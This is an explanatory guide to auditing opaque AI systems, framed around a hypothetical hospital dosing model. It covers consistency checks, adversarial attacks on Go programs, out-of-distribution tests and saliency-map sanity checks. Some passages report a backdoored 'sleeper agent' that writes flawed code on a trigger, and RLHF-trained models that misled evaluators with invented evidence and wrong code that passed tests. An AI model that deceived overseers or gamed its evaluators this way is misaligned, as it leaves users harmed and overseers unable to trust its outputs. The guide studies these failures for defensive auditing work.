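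Choices that humans are unlikely to make are often just bad ones. *Maia-2* found that all the models it tested were worse at predicting weaker moves, since people try to avoid mistakes and the mistakes they do make are fairly random. Requiring a high machine score removes choices that the system also rates as bad, but not those it overrates, and very high scores are especially likely to be inflated. The flagged cases will therefore be a mixture of insights, errors and proxy exploitation.

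Some researchers use the same combination to search for discoveries. *Accelerating science with human versus alien artificial intelligences* (2021) ranked materials by their scientific plausibility and their distance from existing researchers' experience. The method could be set to imitate human experts or avoid them. *Accelerating science with human-aware artificial intelligence* (2023) checked plausibility with scores from theory, counting a material as plausible if it scored above the average of those that scientists had already found to have the desired property.

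*The Alien Space of Science* (2026) applies the idea to research directions. One model learns from papers which combinations of ideas are coherent, and another estimates which combinations existing researchers are likely to produce. The method then looks for coherent combinations that researchers are unlikely to think of. Coherence is a proxy for quality, and a model that learned it from existing papers may reject a good idea because it doesn't resemble them.

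### Warning signs in the model

An auditor can also look for signs that the system is on unfamiliar ground, without asking what an expert would do.

One sign is uncertainty, but a single model's reported confidence can be badly wrong, as AlphaGo's was in game four. A better test is to train several copies of the model from different random starting weights and compare their answers. If two copies recommend half the usual dose, two the full dose and one double, the half dose may reflect chance more than the patient's record. But all the copies learn from the same data and score, so they can share a mistake. If the score rewards the wrong thing, all five may confidently recommend the same harmful dose. This method is therefore better at finding errors than at finding proxy exploitation.

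Another sign is an input unlike the training data, which researchers call *out-of-distribution*. A common test records the activations $h$ that a patient's record produces in one of the network's layers and measures how far they are from the average $\mu$ for the training patients:

$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)$$

Here $\Sigma$ describes how much the activations normally vary and how they vary together. A difference counts for more in directions where the training patients' activations hardly varied. The test might pick out a 104-year-old with a rare blood disorder. It could miss her if the network had learned to ignore the disorder, because her activations might then look ordinary. It also can't detect that a model was trained to predict the wrong thing. Obermeyer and colleagues' audit found that the software had underrated patients who were a large and ordinary part of the population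 it served.

Auditors can also search for unusual activity inside the network while it produces an answer, for example with a *probe*, a small classifier that reads a property from a model's activations. MacDiarmid and colleagues used one to detect flawed code from a "sleeper agent", a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write such code when a trigger appeared. The probe achieved an AUROC of 99.3%, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen flawed program a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good one 99.3% of the time. Wen and colleagues tried a similar probe, with some improvements, on a model that had learned to write misleading code through training on a flawed reward, and the probe did little better than chance. Success on a planted fault is therefore weak evidence that a probe will detect other faults.

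Even an accurate detector produces many false alarms when bad outputs are rare. Suppose 50 of 10,000 recommendations are bad, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the others. It will flag 45 bad recommendations and about 500 good ones, so only about 8% of its alerts will be real. The detector still helps, because an auditor will find bad recommendations about 17 times as often among its alerts as in a random sample.

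### Wrong answers that experts accept

Most of these methods find outputs that look strange to somebody, so they can miss a wrong answer that comes with a convincing justification. This is a particular concern with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), which trains a system to produce answers that people approve of, usually through a reward model.

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to judge it and could run their own tests. Evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

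The question-answering experiment used two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on people's general preferences between chatbot answers. The programming experiment gave reward for passing the two simplest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on simple tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
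|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models became hardly any more accurate. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. After RLHF, the question-answering model was better at inventing evidence and keeping its arguments consistent. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read, and its incorrect programs could pass all the evaluators' tests.

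Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously challenged these results. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they found that the training code had cut the passages so short that the model could not have worked out the answer to about 86–88% of the questions. The reward models did not see the passages at all. The system therefore had little chance of learning to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound convincing.

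Chandna and colleagues repeated the question-answering experiment that used the general reward, this time with a newer language model, complete passages and some smaller changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and they saw no reward hacking. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not return. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model, whose training code had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

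*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They say cutting off long inputs is common, and they withheld the passages from the task-specific reward model on purpose because people with limited time can't check long documents either. They stand by their claim that the misleading behaviour was unintended. The critics accept that training on human approval can create an incentive to mislead, and would be somewhat surprised if the cut-off text explained most of the programming result.

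The evidence no longer supports the claim that ordinary RLHF generally has this effect. It still shows that evaluators accepted more wrong answers from these particular models, whose training rewarded answers without properly checking them. An auditor should therefore ask whether whoever scored the system's answers could tell which ones were right. If the hospital had trained its system on doctors' approval of short written justifications, the doctors often could not have told whether the system's answers were right.

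The auditor also needs a random sample of the outputs that experts accepted without difficulty, checked against the patients' later health, a much larger set of tests, or other evidence stronger than another quick opinion. If 1% of accepted outputs were wrong, a random sample of 300 would have only about a 5% chance of containing no errors. Finding no errors in such a sample is therefore good evidence that the error rate is below 1%, provided the check would have caught them.

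## Testing for error when nobody knows the right answer

Nobody at the hospital knows the right dose for the 70-year-old woman, so nobody can mark the system's answer right or wrong. But her cardiologists know how the right answers to some related questions must compare. For example, the right dose is the same whether her weight is entered in kilograms or in correctly labelled pounds. If the system recommends half a dose for one version of her record and a full dose for the other, at least one recommendation is wrong.

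A *consistency check* tests whether a model's answers to related questions can all be true together, without requiring anyone to know the right answers. Software engineers call this *metamorphic testing*, and *Scalability and Validation of Big Data Bioinformatics Software* traces it to work by Chen and colleagues in 1998. *An innovative approach for testing bioinformatics programs using metamorphic testing* retells one of their examples, a program that finds the shortest path between two points in a network. A tester may not know the length of the shortest path from A to B, but if every link runs both ways, the shortest path from B to A must be the same length.

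Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, applied the idea to AI systems whose answers people cannot verify. For a model $f$ and inputs $x_1, x_2, \ldots$, a consistent model satisfies

$$P(x_1, x_2, \ldots) \implies Q(f(x_1), f(x_2), \ldots)$$

$P$ is a relation that people can confirm between the inputs, and $Q$ is a relation that the true answers must satisfy whenever $P$ holds. If $P$ holds and the model's answers violate $Q$, at least one answer is wrong, but the check doesn't show which.

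In chess, if White and Black swap positions and it becomes the other side's turn, the player to move must have the same chances as before. In forecasting, Argentina can't win the World Cup without surviving the group stage, so a model that gives it a 50% chance of winning must give it at least a 50% chance of surviving. In bail decisions, a worse criminal record should not turn a refusal into an approval. Fluri and colleagues gave the language model GPT-3.5-turbo the records of 1,560 suspects, along with ten altered versions of each. In 78 cases, or 5%, the model refused bail on the original record and approved it on a worse one.

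### Contradictions in a superhuman chess program

Fluri and colleagues' main subject was Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays far better than any human. It rates a position from −1, a certain loss for the player to move, to 1, a certain win. They ran four checks:

- **Forced moves.** If a player has only one legal move, playing it should not change the evaluation.
- **Board transformations.** If there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board should not change it either.
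- **Position mirroring.** The evaluation should stay the same when the two sides exchange positions.
- **Recommended moves.** The evaluation should stay about the same after the program's own best move, because it is supposed to assume best play already.

The table shows how often two evaluations that should have matched differed by more than a given amount. A difference of 0.5 is a quarter of the distance between a certain loss and a certain win.

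| Check | Positions | Over 0.05 | Over 0.1 | Over 0.25 | Over 0.5 | Over 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 6.1% | 0.6% | 0.09% | 0.02% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.4% | 0.05% | 0.01% | <0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.07% | 0.01% | <0.01% | 0% |

Large contradictions were rare, but they still occurred in about 180 of the 200,000 positions (0.09%). In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, the estimate fell to 0% because White could now force checkmate. An expert who could not explain the recommendation would have been right to distrust it, and comparing Leela's two evaluations was enough to expose the mistake.

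Leela normally searched 400 positions before giving an evaluation. Searching eight times as many cut failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6, depending on the check and the size of the discrepancy. If that trend continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take roughly 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling also understates the worst failures. Fluri and colleagues tried a genetic algorithm, which keeps the positions that produce the biggest discrepancies and varies them to make new ones. With Leela searching 1,600 positions, the algorithm's first run found discrepancies above 0.75 in 0.09% of its positions, compared with 0.01% for random search. The two methods did about equally well at finding discrepancies above 0.1, and random search found more above 0.05.

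Stockfish, which searches differently, also failed some checks of every kind, so the contradictions are not unique to Leela's design.

### Superhuman Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Researchers have found blunders that a Go program makes reliably once an opponent knows how to provoke them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched ten million positions per move. Yet the opponent loses to amateurs. It beats KataGo because KataGo misjudges the safety of its own stones when they form a large ring, and lets the opponent capture them all.

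Other superhuman Go programs have the same weakness, and human experts have beaten them without a computer's help. Beginners can easily learn to avoid the danger. A program can therefore play far better than any professional on average and still make mistakes an amateur would see. The hospital's system might likewise outperform its cardiologists across thousands of patients and still be badly wrong about one.

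*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean et al., 2024) tested three defences, and newly trained opponents beat each of them. KataGo's developer had already added hand-made examples of the dangerous positions to its training. The updated program resisted the original opponent completely, but a new opponent won 56% of its games against the May 2024 version, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.

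Tseng and colleagues then ran nine rounds of training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. The final KataGo usually beat all the attackers it had trained against, but the next attacker won 42% of its games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defender, won 81% of its games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when KataGo searched 4,096, so the defensive training had helped somewhat. The third defence replaced KataGo's type of neural network with a *vision transformer*, which processes the board differently. That program lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it.

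Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already seen. The new attacks mostly exploited rings of slightly different shapes, which humans found no harder to handle. If a developer fixes every failure in an auditor's report, the auditor needs new test cases to check whether the underlying weakness is gone.

### Language models that contradict themselves

Language models fail consistency checks much more often than Leela does. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-4 separately for the probability that an event would happen and the probability that it would not. The two should add up to 100%, but the total was off by more than 20 percentage points for 10.9% of questions. On a harder check involving conditional probabilities, 58.8% of cases counted as strong violations.

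A gap of a given size matters more near certainty than in the middle of the scale. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, therefore treated forecasts as betting prices and calculated the profit a trader could guarantee by exploiting their contradictions. If a model gives probability $p$ to an event and $q$ to its opposite, the guaranteed profit is

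$$-2\log\left(\sqrt{p(1-q)}+\sqrt{(1-p)q}\right)$$

Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its opposite give an inconsistency score of about 0.010, which Paleka and colleagues used as the threshold for failure. Forecasts of 89% and 1% also miss 100% by ten points, but they score about 0.057. OpenAI's reasoning model o1-mini failed this check on 58% of questions taken from prediction markets, and failed on 56% when the second question only reworded the first.

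Newer models still contradict themselves. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (Yuan, Alur and colleagues, 2026) tested a forecasting system that used GPT-5.1 and web search. The system's mean squared error on the check of opposites was 0.047, or a typical gap of about 22 percentage points.

Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, used a more demanding check on seven current models. One question asked for the probability that a textile plant would close, given reports from several sources. In separate conversations, each model also estimated the chance that one source was careful, and the chance of closure if that source was careful or careless. These estimates have to fit the *law of total probability*:

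$$P(X)=\sum_z P(z)\,P(X\mid z)$$

In the correct answers, the source has a 25.8% chance of being careful. The chance of closure is 11.4% if it is careful and 37.4% if it isn't, which implies an overall chance of 30.7%. Across all questions of this kind, direct answers differed from the implied ones by an average of only 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had substantial contradictions in their answers, which persisted when Potash reworded the questions.

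All seven models almost always passed simpler checks, such as whether the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%. This seems to conflict with the GPT-5.1 result. A likely reason for the difference is that Potash put all the evidence in the question, while the forecasting system gathered evidence separately each time and may have found different articles. An auditor should therefore test the whole system people use, including its search tools, as well as the model.

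Potash also knew the right answers, so he could test whether contradictions signal mistakes. In every model, answers with larger contradictions tended to be less accurate, with correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Part of this correlation is unavoidable, because two estimates that are far apart can't both be close to the truth. The models differed in which estimate was more accurate. In the largest contradictions, the implied answer was closer to the truth 64% of the time for Gemini 3.8 Flash but 28% for Claude Haiku 5.5. The study was small, with 95 items common to all seven models, so these percentages are rough.

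Language models show a similar weakness in logical reasoning. *LGMT* (2026) introduced 20 ways to rewrite a logic problem so that the effect on its answer is known, and tested six models on 3,091 groups of related problems. The models were especially sensitive to changes in the symbols and in the wording of the conclusion.

### Writing checks for a new domain

To write checks for an unfamiliar system, an auditor needs people who know the subject well enough to say how the right answers must relate, even if they can't give the answers themselves. For the hospital's dosing system, the work could go like this:

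1. **Measure the noise.** Submit the same record several times. *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios* gave language models identical hospital cases five times each, and individual models changed their recommendation up to 40% of the time. With that much variation, one difference between two versions of a record means little, although nobody should rely on a single answer from such a system either.
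2. **Collect relations.** Ask doctors and pharmacists which changes to a record must leave the dose alone, which must change it, and which can move it in only one direction. *Metamorphic Evidence as a Runtime Reliability Signal for Small Language Models* explains why an auditor needs changes that must alter the answer. A model that ignores an important fact will pass every test in which the answer is supposed to stay the same.
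3. **Look for exceptions.** Ask someone else to think of a patient for whom each relation would fail. The *LGMT* tool uses a program to verify that a new logical relation is sound, but in medicine a person usually has to do this.
4. **Build the altered records.** Change one fact at a time, and update everything calculated from it. Otherwise the system may be reacting to a record that could not exist.
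5. **Set the tolerance, then run the checks.** Decide beforehand how large a difference counts as a failure. Test the suspect case, a few hundred ordinary ones, and then cases chosen by a search for large contradictions.

It can be hard to tell whether a changed answer is an error. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* tested three chatbots on the cases of 67 patients with unruptured brain aneurysms. All three committed to a recommendation in every case written in the third person. When the cases were written as if by an anxious patient, Claude did not commit to one in 13 of the 67. The aneurysms were the same, but a good doctor might also respond differently to a frightened patient, so the change isn't clearly an error. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) found that changes to gender and writing style affected language models' treatment recommendations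 more than they affected human ones.

Suppose the drug leaves the body through the kidneys, the usual dose is 10 mg and the system recommends 5 mg for the 70-year-old woman. The checks on her record might produce these invented results:

| Change to her record | What the right dose must do | System's new dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight in pounds, correctly labelled | Stay the same | 5 mg | Pass |
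| Same medicines, listed in another order | Stay the same | 5 mg | Pass |
| A past life-threatening reaction to this drug | Fall to zero | 0 mg | Pass |
| Kidney function falls from 50 to 40 ml a minute | Stay the same or fall | 10 mg | Fail |

The system has made a mistake, because a patient who clears the drug more slowly should not get more of it. But the mistake could be either the 5 mg dose at a kidney function of 50 or the 10 mg dose at 40. To narrow it down, the auditor can vary kidney function from 30 to 70 and keep everything else the same. If the system recommends 5 mg only around 50, and 10 mg on either side, the woman's half dose looks like the mistake. If it recommends 5 mg everywhere except at 40, the 10 mg dose is more likely to be the mistake, and her half dose is still unexplained.

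The auditor can also adapt the recommended-move check from chess by having the system predict the patient's risk of returning to hospital on each dose. If it predicts a lower risk at 10 mg than at the dose it recommended, its recommendation contradicts its prediction.

The experts' relation may itself be wrong, especially if the system has found something new, so relations based on arithmetic, units or well-measured physiology are safer than those based on current practice. *The first steps in the evaluation of a "black-box" decision support tool*, a plan for testing the cancer adviser Watson for Oncology, has a good method for building test cases. It creates artificial patients for every point at which some fact could change the recommendation, and tries several ages. It then compares the results with Dutch treatment guidelines, which is reasonable for finding disagreements. But an auditor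 who counted every disagreement as an error would reject any new insight that departs from the guidelines.

### What a pass means

If the relation being checked is sound, a failed check proves that the system is wrong somewhere, but a pass proves much less. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes several of their checks, including those for opposites and rewordings.

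Consistency is also easier to improve than accuracy. When Fluri and colleagues instructed GPT-4 to consider each question alongside its opposite, serious failures on opposites fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on rewordings rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Paleka and colleagues adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with its answers to related questions. The adjusted forecasts did better on the checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on other checks or on accuracy. Yuan and colleagues tried several ways of reconciling the GPT-5.1 system's forecasts. Replacing the forecasts with a nearby set that had no contradictions improved the usual error score by only 2.8%. Having a language model with no special training reconcile them removed every measured contradiction but made the error score 4% worse.

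Developers can also train a model to be coherent, as *Revealed Rationality* (2026) proposes. This training can raise the model's score on consistency checks without improving its answers. An auditor should ask which checks the developers used in training and keep some others private.

The biggest gap in these checks is proxy exploitation, because a system that consistently optimises for the wrong objective can pass them all. Even if the half dose keeps the woman out of hospital for a month but reduces her chance of long-term survival, the system can still recommend the same dose whichever units her weight is in, lower the dose when her kidneys get worse, and predict returns to hospital within 30 days that fit its recommendations perfectly. The health software that predicted costs instead of illness would probably have passed similar tests, since patients with more illnesses usually cost more.

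Passing the checks can even raise the probability that an output is proxy exploitation. Suppose the cardiologists begin with a 50% chance that the half dose is an error, 30% that it is proxy exploitation and 20% that it is an insight, and that 40% of errors would pass the checks, along with 95% of insights and 95% of cases of proxy exploitation. After a pass, the chance of error falls to about 30%, while proxy exploitation rises to 42% and insight to 28%. Proxy exploitation is still one and a half times as likely as insight, as it was before the checks.

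Consistency checks can catch proxy exploitation when it depends on a fact that should not matter. If the hospital's score counts only returns to the same hospital, the system might learn to take less care with patients who live closer to a different one. The auditor could change the woman's address without changing her medical record and see whether the dose changes. But someone has to suspect that flaw before they can write the check.

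## Explaining an output by the inputs that drove it

Suppose the half dose for the 70-year-old woman passes every consistency check her cardiologists can think of. They would still need to find out whether it depended on a medical fact, such as her kidney function, or on something irrelevant, like the ward that filed her record.

*Feature attribution* methods estimate how much each part of the input contributed to an output. Counterfactual methods look for changes to the input that would have changed the output. Some developers need neither, because they use a model simple enough to read. (A language model can also produce written reasons for its answer, but those reasons are another output and need separate tests.) At best, these methods show what drove an output, but not whether the output is good.

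### Saliency maps

When the input is an image, an attribution usually takes the form of a *saliency map*, a picture that highlights the pixels with the most influence. The simplest map shows the *gradient*,

$$E(x)=\frac{\partial S}{\partial x}$$

where $x$ is the image and $S$ is the model's score for, say, pneumonia. For each pixel, the gradient is the rate at which the score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. A program runs the X-ray through the network, works backwards from the score through each layer to the pixels, and displays the result.

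The gradient can miss an important pixel if the score has levelled off. Suppose the score rises from 0 to 1 as a pixel's brightness goes from 0 to 0.5, then stays at 1. At a brightness of 0.8 the gradient is zero, even though the score would be 0 if the pixel were black. *Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging the gradients along a path from a baseline image $b$, often a black one, and multiplying by how far the pixel has moved from the baseline:

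$$\text{credit}_i=(x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 g_i\big(b+t\,(x-b)\big)\,dt$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, and $t$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual image. In the example, the pixel gets its full credit of 1. Among the many other variants, *SmoothGrad* averages the maps of several noisy copies of the image, and *GradCAM* highlights regions in a late layer of the network instead of single pixels. *Guided backpropagation* discards negative values on the way back through the layers, which makes the map look sharper. All these methods require the model's weights, or a developer willing to run the calculation.

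### Dividing the credit between inputs

*Shapley values* come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. To apply them to the woman's dose, the auditor first picks a baseline patient, such as a 55-year-old with a kidney function of 90 ml a minute. The woman is 70 and has a kidney function of 50. Suppose these are the only two differences, and the system recommends these doses:

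| | Age 55 | Age 70 |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney function 90 | 10 mg | 9 mg |
| Kidney function 50 | 8 mg | 5 mg |

The auditor has to explain a drop in dose from 10 mg to 5 mg. Changing the age first lowers the dose by 1 mg, and then changing the kidney function lowers it by another 4 mg. In the opposite order, kidney function accounts for 2 mg and age for 3 mg. Averaging the two orders attributes 2 mg of the drop to age and 3 mg to kidney function, which add up to the full 5 mg.

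With $n$ facts, the Shapley value of fact $i$ is its average effect over every possible order:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\big[v(\text{facts before } i,\text{ and } i)-v(\text{facts before } i)\big]$$

Here $v$ is the system's output when the listed facts take the patient's values and the rest take the baseline's. A record with 46 facts has about 70 trillion combinations, so programs use a sample of them. The most popular program is SHAP, by Lundberg and Lee. A related method, LIME, makes random changes to the input and fits a simple linear model to the system's responses. By default, SHAP queries the system 500 times for each explanation and LIME 5,000 times, according to *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026).

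The result depends on the baseline. If the auditor compares the woman with a 70-year-old whose kidney function is 90, the method attributes all of the 4 mg difference to kidney function and none to age. Neither result is wrong, but "kidney function lowered the dose by 3 mg" means little unless the reader knows which patient the auditor compared her with.

Mixing two patients' facts can create a patient who could not exist, and the system may respond oddly to such records. Rawal and colleagues point out that when a system gives only a yes or no, most small changes to the input leave the answer the same, so the auditor learns little from them. An auditor of a system that chooses between two doses should therefore ask for the scores behind the choice.

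### Changing the input until the output changes

A *counterfactual explanation* gives a change to the input that would have produced a different output. To find one for the woman, the auditor could decide that any dose of at least 8 mg counts as different, list the facts that may change, and search for the smallest change that produces such a dose. In the table above, an age of 55 would be enough, and a kidney function of 75 might be too. If both are, the auditor has to decide how many years of age count as much as one millilitre of kidney function to tell which change is smaller.

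Counterfactuals are easier to check than attributions, because anyone who can query the system can confirm one with a single extra query. The auditor doesn't need the model's weights, although gradients can speed up the search for counterfactuals. But many methods look for the fewest changes, and Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, note that this often produces suggestions that people cannot act on or will not follow. For example, the woman can't become 55. A counterfactual also describes how the system responds to a different number in her record, which may differ from what would happen to her if her kidneys improved.

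### Models simple enough to read

A *generalised additive model* gives each fact its own graph, reads one number off each graph and adds them up:

$$\text{score}=\beta_0+f_1(x_1)+f_2(x_2)+\cdots \qquad p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{score}}}$$

If 10% of patients die, the starting score $\beta_0$ is about −2.2. In one such model for pneumonia, a temperature above 41.5°C adds a point or more. Adding one point gives −1.2, or a 23% chance of death if the patient's other facts add nothing. A doctor can see exactly how many points a fever adds by looking at the temperature graph, because the model uses that same graph to calculate the score.

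Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, used a version that also has graphs for a few pairs of facts, such as age and cancer. They found no loss of accuracy compared with two less readable methods, random forests and boosted trees. When trained on 195,901 patients to predict 30-day readmission, the readable version had an AUROC of 78.3%, compared with 76.7% for random forests and 78.4% for boosted trees. But the readmission model had 4,456 terms, far too many to study one by one, so they looked at the largest terms for individual patients. This approach suits tables of named facts but would be of little use for X-rays, because a graph of the risk from a single pixel would mean nothing to a doctor.

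| Method | Access the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Gradient-based saliency map | The weights, or a developer who will compute gradients |
| SHAP | About 500 extra queries per explanation by default |
| LIME | About 5,000 extra queries per explanation by default |
| Counterfactual search | Repeated queries |
| Readable model | The training data, and a hospital willing to switch to the new model |

### Why asthma seemed to protect pneumonia patients

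In the mid-1990s, researchers tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. Home treatment is cheaper, and it is safer for people who don't need to be in hospital. On one set of records, neural networks had an AUROC of 86%, compared with 77% for *logistic regression*, which gives each fact about a patient a single weight and adds up the results.

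Another program in the study learned if-then rules, including one that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Caruana and colleagues explain that this pattern in the records was real, because doctors usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If a hospital had used the prediction to decide whom to admit, it would have sent asthma patients home without the treatment that was keeping them alive.

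The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern. They could have fixed that problem, for example by removing asthma from the data, but they worried about patterns they had not found. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the networks might have learned that pregnancy was protective. The researchers rejected the networks and chose logistic regression. It had also learned that asthma lowered the risk, but they could see the weight and change it.

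Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained their readable model on 9,847 of the patients from the study and tested it on another 4,352. Its AUROC was 85.7%, compared with 84.3% for logistic regression. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that the original study had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, perhaps because these patients too got earlier and more aggressive care. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a talk abstract on the same work, explains that nobody noticed those patterns because the 1990s program had learned no rules about chest pain or heart disease, although the neural networks had probably learned the patterns.

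The graphs also exposed problems in the data. The risk from heart rate was strangely flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, and no patient had a recorded rate in that range. Staff had apparently entered zero for everyone whose heart rate they considered normal.

A model that predicts deaths under existing treatment is suitable for some purposes. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says the unrepaired model suits health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatment. Insurers want to know who will die given the care they normally get. The hospital wants to know who would be in danger without that care, so for its purposes the model's predictions were a case of proxy exploitation.

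The doctors recognised the problem because they already knew how hospitals treat asthma. Without that knowledge, they could have mistaken the pattern for an insight and looked for a way asthma protects the lungs. Caruana and colleagues warn against reading even a fully readable model as an account of causes. The same warning applies to researchers who look for discoveries in a model's explanations, as some have done with photographs of the retina.

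### X-ray models that recognised the hospital

A bad pattern is harder to spot in an image model because the pattern may have no name. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on X-rays from different hospital systems. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A network could tell which of these two sources an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so a pneumonia detector could do well by recognising the hospital. A detector trained on X-rays from both had an AUROC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third hospital system.

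Saliency maps helped show how the network recognised the hospital. They were often brightest at the corners of the image, where staff place metal markers. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks meant to detect COVID-19 also relied on markers and other features unrelated to the disease.

A saliency map can expose a shortcut confined to one part of an image, such as a metal marker. It is much less useful when the shortcut is spread across the image, like the contrast of a particular scanner. If a map highlights the lungs, the model might be detecting pneumonia there or picking up the scanner's contrast from the same pixels. Testing the model at a hospital that supplied none of its training data gives better evidence than a map of whether it relies on a shortcut.

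### Maps that barely change when the model does

A saliency map can look convincing because it outlines the object in the picture. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, 2018) tested whether such maps depend on the model at all. They took a network trained to recognise objects and replaced its weights with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting from the layer nearest the output, and drew a new map after each step. By the end, the network retained nothing it had learned, so a map that had explained its behaviour should have changed completely.

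Plain gradient maps and GradCAM maps changed when the researchers randomised the network's layers. Guided backpropagation, alone or combined with GradCAM, produced almost the same map however many layers they randomised. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, but the signs of the attributions, which show whether each pixel raised or lowered the score, soon bore no relation to the originals. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by the input, and the picture's structure dominates the product. Someone comparing the maps by eye could have missed that the network had changed.

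In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they had memorised over 95% of the wrong answers. These networks did no better than chance on new images, but guided backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit in an image, which looked like a sensible explanation. They compare the failed methods to an edge detector, which also draws a plausible outline without using the model or its training data.

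Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the similarity between maps may come from the test images rather than a flaw in the methods. If an image contains a single white digit on a black background, a method should highlight the digit for the trained network, and a random network may respond to the digit too. Similar maps for the two networks would then not be evidence of a flaw in the method.

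They designed tasks in which the right map would look different. In one, they joined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and trained a network to name the object from one group. Both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both pictures for a random network. Guided backpropagation can therefore respond to what a model has learned, at least on some tasks.

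This reply defends guided backpropagation well, but it also makes the test less useful. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that passing may be too weak a condition to separate good methods from bad ones. A method that drew fresh random noise every time would pass, since no two of its maps would match. *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021) similarly reports that every method it compared passed on a synthetic task.

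*A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) modified two of the methods so that the bird's outline largely disappeared once the weights were random. Researchers still use the test. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps looked more alike on one measure of correlation than on another, so an auditor should choose the measure before running the test.

### The same attribution for opposite behaviour

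Even an attribution that does depend on the model may not answer the auditor's question. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for models as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are *complete* and *linear* can fail to do better than random guessing at inferring how the model behaves. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and the baseline output. It is linear if its attributions for the sum of two models equal the sum of its attributions for each model. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

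A reasonable system and a dangerous one can get the same attribution. Suppose a system's only input is kidney function, and it recommends 10 mg at a kidney function of 90 and 5 mg at 50. A complete method has to attribute the whole −5 mg difference to kidney function. It would do so if the system lowered the dose steadily as kidney function fell, which would be reasonable. It would also do so if the system recommended 5 mg only around 50 and went back up to 10 mg at 40, which would be dangerous.

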